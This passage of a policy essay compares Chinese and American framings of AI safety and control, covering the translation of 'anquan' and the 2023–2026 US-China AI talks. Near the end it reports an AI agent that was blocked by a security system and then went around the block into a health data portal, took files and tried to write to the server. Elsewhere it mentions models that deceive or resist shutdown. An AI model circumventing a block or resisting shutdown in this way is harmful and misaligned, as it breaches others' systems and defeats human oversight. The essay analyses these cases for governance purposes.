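Chinese and English framings also differ on international rules. The *Qiushi* website (求是网) argued in November that each sovereign state should choose a system that suits its own conditions, and that nobody should impose a "single regulatory template" (单一监管模板). This approach would protect poorer countries from rules they had no part in writing, and also China's political censorship from foreign objections.

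### Translating 确保安全可控

Xi's second proposal in Shanghai was 强化风险意识，确保安全可控. The last six characters literally mean "ensure *anquan* and controllability". The official translators added AI as the subject and wrote "ensure that AI is secure and controllable". Two other translations of *anquan* would change the sentence's meaning.

| Ensure that AI is … | What an English reader will think of | A system that could meet the description and still do harm |
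|---|---|---|
| Safe and controllable | AI that doesn't injure people | A harmless medical model whose patient records a thief can steal |
| Secure and controllable | AI that hackers and hostile states can't break into | A well-guarded medical model that recommends the wrong dose |
| Reliable and controllable | AI that does its job every time | A missile that never misses |

As translations of Xi's *anquan* (安全), "safe" suggests AI safety research, "secure" suggests state security, and "reliable" suggests engineering. "Reliable" is the worst choice because Xi uses 可靠, the ordinary word for "reliable", later in the speech, in the phrase 安全、可靠、可控. The official English translation of that phrase, "safe, secure and controllable", uses two words for *anquan* and leaves out "reliable".

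In the rest of the paragraph, Xi asks for protection against misuse, for AI to stay under human control, and for countries not to stretch the idea of national security. He is talking about both safety and security, so "safe, secure and controllable" would again be the best translation of 安全可控.

In the bilingual text of Xi's speech, *anquan* appears nine times. The official English translates the first seven only as "security" or "secure", and adds "safety" or "safe" in the last two, where Xi describes China's own record. Someone counting the English words would conclude that Xi mentioned safety only when discussing China. *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), an unofficial translation by Anthropic's Claude that the newsletter Sinocism edited, uses "safety" where the official version first uses "security".

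One official translation changes the meaning more seriously, turning a balance between two goals into a commitment to one of them. Xi said that China had always insisted on 发展和安全并重, giving equal weight to development and *anquan*. In the English version, he said that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development".

Chinese engineers have practical reasons to want separate words for safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao Xingyu, 2026) proposes keeping 安全 (*anquan*) for safety and using 安保 (*anbao*), a word familiar from bodyguards and security treaties, for security. Roughly, safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security means preventing the surroundings from harming the system. In Zhao's example, the makers of a self-driving car have planned for every known road hazard, but an attacker gets past the check on software updates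 and changes how the car detects obstacles. If the reviewers' form lists only an *anquan* problem, they may re-examine the road hazards and never ask how the attacker got in.

The English saying "if it is not secure, it is not safe" becomes almost meaningless if both adjectives are translated as 安全 (*anquan*). Zhao admits that *anquan* is already fixed in the names of Chinese laws and standards, and suggests that authors start with new papers and textbooks. Zhao argues that Chinese researchers already know the difference but have to explain it again each time.

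### Whether the differences are only verbal

For loss of control (失控), the differences between the Chinese and English framings are almost entirely verbal. An American and a Chinese engineer who agreed on a definition could run the same test, such as whether people can switch a model off without it interfering. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that governments disagree about whether bias and misinformation are safety problems, but that there is more agreement about avoiding loss of control. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites the Shanghai AI Laboratory's use of methods shared with British and American testers as a sign that technical practice may be converging. However, it adds that Chinese companies knew about tests for dangerous capabilities but had not yet adopted them systematically.

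The Chinese and US governments have different aims for political content, so even a perfect translation could not settle the argument about it. If TC260 replaced "content security" with "censorship" in every document, Chinese companies would still have to block calls to overthrow the socialist system, and most Americans would still not regard such calls as an AI hazard.

Guo and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that China, the United States and the European Union are governing different things under the same name. They measured which words appeared unusually often near "safety" or 安全 (*anquan*) in official texts from 2023 to 2025. The word most strongly associated with it was "health" in the European texts, "robustness" in the American ones and 稳定 ("stability") in the Chinese ones. They conclude that *anquan* in Chinese policy is "operationally synonymous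 with the maintenance of social order".

Guo and Zhang's own counts don't support such a strong conclusion. They looked at spans of 15 words, apparently moving one word at a time, so a word used once would fall into 15 spans. "Robustness" appears in 15 spans of the American texts, which suggests that officials used it once. 稳定 appears in 135 spans, which suggests about nine uses. Only the European result looks well supported, because "health" appears in 975 spans.

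Of the 135 spans that contain 稳定 (stability), 128 also contain 安全 (*anquan*). But those 128 are only 6% of the 2,294 spans that contain 安全, so Chinese officials usually write about *anquan* without mentioning stability nearby. Some of the nine uses may not concern social order. For example, China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to offer 安全、稳定、持续的服务 ("safe, stable and continuous service"), which is partly about keeping the website running.

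Guo and Zhang also found that the Chinese texts centre on generated content and its labels. This finding is more convincing because it fits what Sheehan and Singer found by different methods. Guo and Zhang accept that official texts may not match what officials do.

The evidence therefore supports the view that both sides fear losing control of AI, and that China also has a political aim most Americans reject. Two governments can also share a fear but give it different priority. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in DigiChina that Chinese decision makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged behind, and began to say more about it as the models caught up. If Lu is right, some of the difference in priority came from China's position in the race and will shrink as Chinese models improve.

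### Naming the main risk

Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University, thinks the words governments choose to describe AI risk are part of their rivalry. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) asks why scientists and officials agree at conferences that AI may threaten human survival and then go home to compete. The blast of a nuclear weapon can be measured, but nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction whether the worst danger from AI is unemployment, discrimination or superintelligence, so governments can promote whichever definition suits them.

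According to Dong, Americans talk about existential risk from frontier models, which presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europeans talk about ethics and trustworthy AI, which extends their experience in regulating data. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance. Dong says companies also frame safety to their own advantage when they favour safety tests that suit their methods.

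This explains why a government repeats one warning more than another, and Dong applies it to China as well as to its rivals. It explains the recent Chinese frameworks less well. TC260 now warns about models that resist shutdown, a danger that, on Dong's account, makes American companies look important. Regulators who chose risks only for national advantage would have little reason to add this one, but a model that resists shutdown is a problem for its owner whichever government named the risk first.

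Dong accepts that the dangers can be real even though people choose how to define them, and wants technical research and emergency plans. Dong doesn't think countries need a single definition, and would prefer that they try different systems and learn from one another. This approach could work for labelling fake videos, because a country can correct a bad rule after a year. It is much riskier for AI that could escape control, because one country's failed experiment might harm all the others.

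## What the framings have meant in international talks

Since 2023, Chinese and American leaders have agreed several times that people should keep control of AI or of weapons that use it. None of the agreed wordings defines control. They have been most precise when control applied to something narrow and familiar, such as a decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

### Bletchley and the scientists' red lines

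In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. Its wording combined control with alignment, and both China and the United States could accept it. A Chinese official could read it as a call for controllable AI, and a Western specialist could read it as a call for alignment. The declaration did not specify whose intent AI should follow, when a system counts as out of control, or what a government must do about such a system, so a country could sign it without changing anything it did.

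Scientists went further in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of Track 2 meetings (unofficial talks between experts) that began in England a month earlier. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao proposed red lines on self-improvement, power seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception. In the English version, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The Chinese version has the same condition, 在人类没有明确批准和协助的情况下.

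Both versions of the red line also leave unclear whether a person must approve each updated model or can approve a long period of self-improvement in advance. Under the looser reading, an executive could approve six months of automated self-improvement at the start and claim to have respected the red line. The difference matters to a company like Zhipu, which plans full self-training.

The title of the dialogues' July 2025 Shanghai statement lists both "alignment and human control" (对齐与人类控制) as goals. Where the English title has "human flourishing", the Chinese has 人类福祉 ("human well-being"), a phrase official writers favour. Such small differences suggest that language was not much of an obstacle for these scientists. They also had an easier task than diplomats, because their signatures did not commit any government.

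### Who decides to launch

China and the United States held only one round of official talks on AI while Joe Biden was in office, according to *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) ("A 'Turning Point' for Chinese and American AI?"), a report by China's state broadcaster, CCTV. The two governments agreed to talk about AI after Xi Jinping met Biden in 2023, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Afterwards the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions.

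In Lima in November 2024, Xi and Biden affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the American version. The Chinese version, 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, can be read in two ways. It can mean keeping humans in control of the decision, or keeping to a decision that humans will control the use of the weapons. The ambiguity is harmless because both readings rule out a machine launching a nuclear missile on its own.

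Both leaders could sign because neither wanted a computer to start a nuclear war, and the promise required no inspections or cuts in weapons. It is still useful because it reserves a particular decision for people.

But it covers only who decides, not the information they are given. CCTV retold an American news report about a US military patrol in international waters. An AI system had wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material, and the crew were preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the intelligence and found that a chatbot had helped to write it. People were in control throughout, but they nearly acted on a machine's mistake. A president with ten minutes to respond to a false warning of attack would have less chance to check it.

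The Lima sentence also does not cover how companies train AI. If a laboratory let a model design, train and test its successor while nobody read the results, the laboratory's government would still be keeping its word as long as the successor had no part in launching nuclear weapons. A similar promise about training would have to name the decisions that people must make, such as whether to start a very large training run or whether a model may change its own safety tests.

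### A new organisation in Shanghai

China has also set up its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (世界人工智能合作组织), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 and which was founded in Shanghai in 2026. Qing Yuan's essay on 求是网 presents it as China's answer to calls from the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America.

For many of these countries, the most pressing AI risk is going without the technology. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital. The essay also contrasts a Western emphasis on individual rights with developing countries' greater concern for their right to fair development. A government with no large models of its own can readily endorse a people-centred approach to AI (以人为本) that promises it computing power and training, but it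 has less reason to devote diplomats' time to models that resist shutdown.

Qing Yuan wants the organisation to help coordinate countries' AI strategies, rules and technical standards, but doesn't explain who would enforce them. Qing Yuan also complains that too many bodies already issue principles without coordinating, a problem that one more body could make worse. The US government is also unlikely to accept rules written in Shanghai. At the November 2026 summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Donald Trump opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

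### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi restarted the government talks when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to a Fudan University analysis from later that month, the visit moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue between the two countries. Concordia AI described Chinese experts as "cautiously optimistic".

The next step came in September, during Xi's state visit to Washington. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that the two countries had just held an AI dialogue. It was their first under Trump; officials had also met in Geneva in 2024. The governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews (2026) quoted both governments' accounts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

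| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two versions are similar except in what they call the technology. Both leave "incident" undefined and promise only to exchange views on risks and benefits. Neither mentions human control, although Xi had asked for it in his talks with Trump on 24 September. According to a Chinese-language report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), Xi wanted to 保持人类对人工智能技术的管控 ("maintain human control over AI technology"). His word for control, 管控 (*guankong*), includes management and supervision, so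 a regulator could claim to provide it by licensing chatbots.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as producing no major breakthrough, but analysts valued the new working groups, which might stop disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which could matter as much for AI as the new channel does.

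### "Super intelligence"

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Beijing's version of the agreement still used "artificial intelligence". When a reporter asked about this on 26 September, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China "attaches importance to the US position and respects the US wording" (中方重视美方的立场，也尊重美方的提法), according to CCTV News' *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026).

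The spokesperson avoided contradicting Trump but, by calling the term "the US wording", implied that China had not adopted it. The spokesperson added that the technology was still developing and that all parties could discuss the matter and seek consensus, which would be unnecessary if the leaders had already agreed.

Three days later, Trump ordered the US government to use the new name. He said that "artificial" means fake, like the media, whereas this technology is real. The order gave regulators 60 days to define "super intelligence", according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The analyst in the headline, Jiang Yuhao, objected that a new name would not fix AI's failure to raise productivity outside the technology industry or a few companies' dominance of research.

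The change causes a more serious problem for safety talks. Specialists already use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, and Chinese scholars use 超级智能, the literal translation of Trump's term, for the same thing. If an American official proposes a ban on unsupervised "super intelligence", a Chinese interpreter can't tell from the words whether the ban covers a machine nobody has built yet or every chatbot in use. The two sides would first need a new term for the kind of AI that most worries safety researchers.

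### Shenzhen and the guardrails

The confusion had already affected the record by 19 November, when Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reported that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition. The deadline for the American definition was still nine days away, and he may have meant either machines that surpass humanity or just AI under its new name.

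Trump told reporters in Washington the next day that he and Xi had agreed on joint guardrails, but he didn't explain what they were. Sputnik's Chinese report, *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026), translated this as "joint safety measures" (共同安全措施) in its headline and "safety rules" (安全规则) in its text. "Rules" implies something that could be broken, whereas "measures" can include steps each country takes by itself. Trump's remark is compatible with his opposition to global regulation, since two countries can make a deal without accepting a worldwide one.

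China's own record contains no such agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only Xi's proposal that the two countries coordinate against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It doesn't mention the AI talks due that month. EconoTimes found that the foreign ministry's account described no safety mechanism, though it said Trump had called for cooperation on "super intelligence". Beijing was evidently willing to use Trump's term when reporting his words.

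The American account of an understanding on military AI is also one-sided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work.

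If Bessent reported it correctly, the understanding is broader than the Lima agreement but weaker. It covers all military decisions that use AI, not just nuclear ones, but humans need only be "involved". An officer who releases a swarm of armed drones in the morning is arguably involved in every attack they make that day, even if the drones choose the targets. Under a promise of human control, the officer would at least have to be able to call them back.

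Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. In the full text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they repeat that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise talks on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration doesn't mention AI. The leaders could have added Russia to the Lima promise in one sentence, so the omission is disappointing, though it doesn't show that any of them has abandoned human control.

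### Whether talks can skip the basics

People who want more cooperation draw different lessons from this history. In May 2024, Concordia AI's Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse discussed their report *The State of AI Safety in China* on a podcast. The podcast's introduction concluded that China's government and AI community already knew the risks and that international coordination was therefore "quite possible". On this view, Western visitors can skip explaining why AI might escape control and go straight to discussing tests, reporting and emergency plans.

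Events since then have strengthened the first half of this argument. Chinese regulators now list deception and resistance to shutdown among the faults of AI models, so their officials would recognise either problem if American officials raised it. But the two sides could agree on every threat and still refuse to accept limits or let each other's inspectors into laboratories. The generals or trade negotiators in a Chinese delegation may also be unaware of the dangers the regulators have identified.

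### Safety and export controls

Many Chinese commentators think Americans discredit AI safety when they ask for it together with chip controls. *Global Times* made this argument in its attack on Amodei. Qing Yuan blames repeated export controls and exclusive clubs for a loss of trust that holds back cooperation on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. When the United States signed an AI supply-chain agreement with nine other countries in November, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to ideological dividing lines and "closed and exclusive small circles" (封闭排他的小圈子), according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

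Events in 2026 show that chip controls don't prevent all agreement. China accepted the incident channel two weeks after Amodei's essay and the official attacks on American policy. Washington tightened its limits on advanced AI chips shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still asked for coordination on safety. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quoted analysts who expected the new limits to test the relationship, but the leaders kept talking.

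However, these agreements required little of either side. Chip controls may still prevent more demanding ones, such as limits on training, because of the dispute over whether a slowdown would lock in America's lead. Negotiators can't settle that dispute with softer language, but they could discuss incidents and chips in separate meetings so that a disagreement over one doesn't end talks on the other.

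### Shared words and different commitments

A more sceptical reading is that phrases like "human control" let both governments look responsible without promising the same thing. Qing Yuan's essay comes close to saying this. It observes that countries broadly agree on principles such as putting people first (以人为本) but understand fairness, safety and the priority of development differently. They therefore struggle to turn the principles into technical standards and law, and discuss them at length without deciding anything (久议不决).

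The sceptics are right about most of the 2026 record, but vague language was of some use in September, when it let officials create a channel without settling what to call the technology. It becomes dangerous when one side relies on a meaning that the other never accepted. If American officials believe that "human control" bars China from automating AI research, and Chinese officials believe it means licensing the results, each may later accuse the other of cheating.

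### What campaigns can and can't carry across

Western campaigners for AI safety use open letters, petitions, street protests and appeals to voters. In China, citizens can't vote the leadership out and organisers of a public campaign risk punishment, so copying these methods would probably fail and might endanger the people involved. The campaigners' demands may also appeal less in China, since students surveyed at two elite Beijing universities were much more supportive of government regulation than of a pause in AI development.

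Chinese scientists have taken up foreign technical work much more readily than foreign petitions, judging by Zhou Bowen's AI-45° Law and his laboratory's tests. They can adapt foreign tools, argue for them in official committees and present them as their own contribution. A Western group with a limited budget would therefore probably achieve more by publishing a good test with Chinese documentation than by translating its petition.

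### Glossaries

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019. Their work has included agreeing on terms. Tsinghua's distinction between two meanings of 失控 ("loss of control") would help the staff of an incident channel, who need to know whether anyone can still stop the system.

So far, glossaries have given experts usable definitions, but the September agreement contains none of them. Officials couldn't even agree on one name for the technology. A glossary for negotiators should therefore probably start with the few words in texts the governments have already signed, such as "incident", "involved" and "control", and give examples of what each word does and doesn't cover.

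### Incident reporting

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the talks. Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society told CCTV that he understood it was already running. Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's global policy work, compared it to the "red telephone", an encrypted telegraph link that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 after slow communication had nearly led to war during the Cuban missile crisis.

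The same CCTV report described a case that shows how such a channel could be used. In June 2026, a security system blocked an OpenAI agent that was collecting Australian medical data. The agent found another way into a government health institute's data portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI didn't notice until August, and told the Australians on 10 September.

If the agent had entered a Chinese government server, officials in Beijing might have taken it for an American intelligence operation. A quick message that no one had ordered the intrusion could have calmed them. But Washington can't send that message until the company notices and reports the intrusion. Beijing would also have to believe it, and both governments could be tempted to blame a deliberate attack on a rogue agent. A useful channel therefore needs incident-reporting deadlines for companies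 and some technical evidence the other side can examine, such as the agent's activity logs.

Qing Yuan offers a Chinese argument for common reporting rules. In 2026, flaws in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries, and differences in what each country reported, and when, delayed the response. American officials have reason to hesitate because Chinese rules already require technology suppliers to report software flaws to the government within two days, and that information could help state hackers. The governments could begin with past incidents and flaws that companies have already fixed.

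### Joint testing

Joint testing has produced less. It isn't in the September wording on AI, and the closest thing to it in practice is the Shanghai AI Laboratory's use of a British institute's software. Tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons are hard to share, because the results reveal what a rival's model can do and the test questions can be dangerous.

Tests of whether people can switch a model off are more promising. Each country could run the same test on its own models and exchange the method and results without handing over the models. The results would reveal little about weapons or commercial secrets, so they would be nearly as safe to share as the disaster-relief work that Qing Yuan wants to start with. The tests would also deal directly with loss of control and give "human control" a meaning that engineers in both countries could check.
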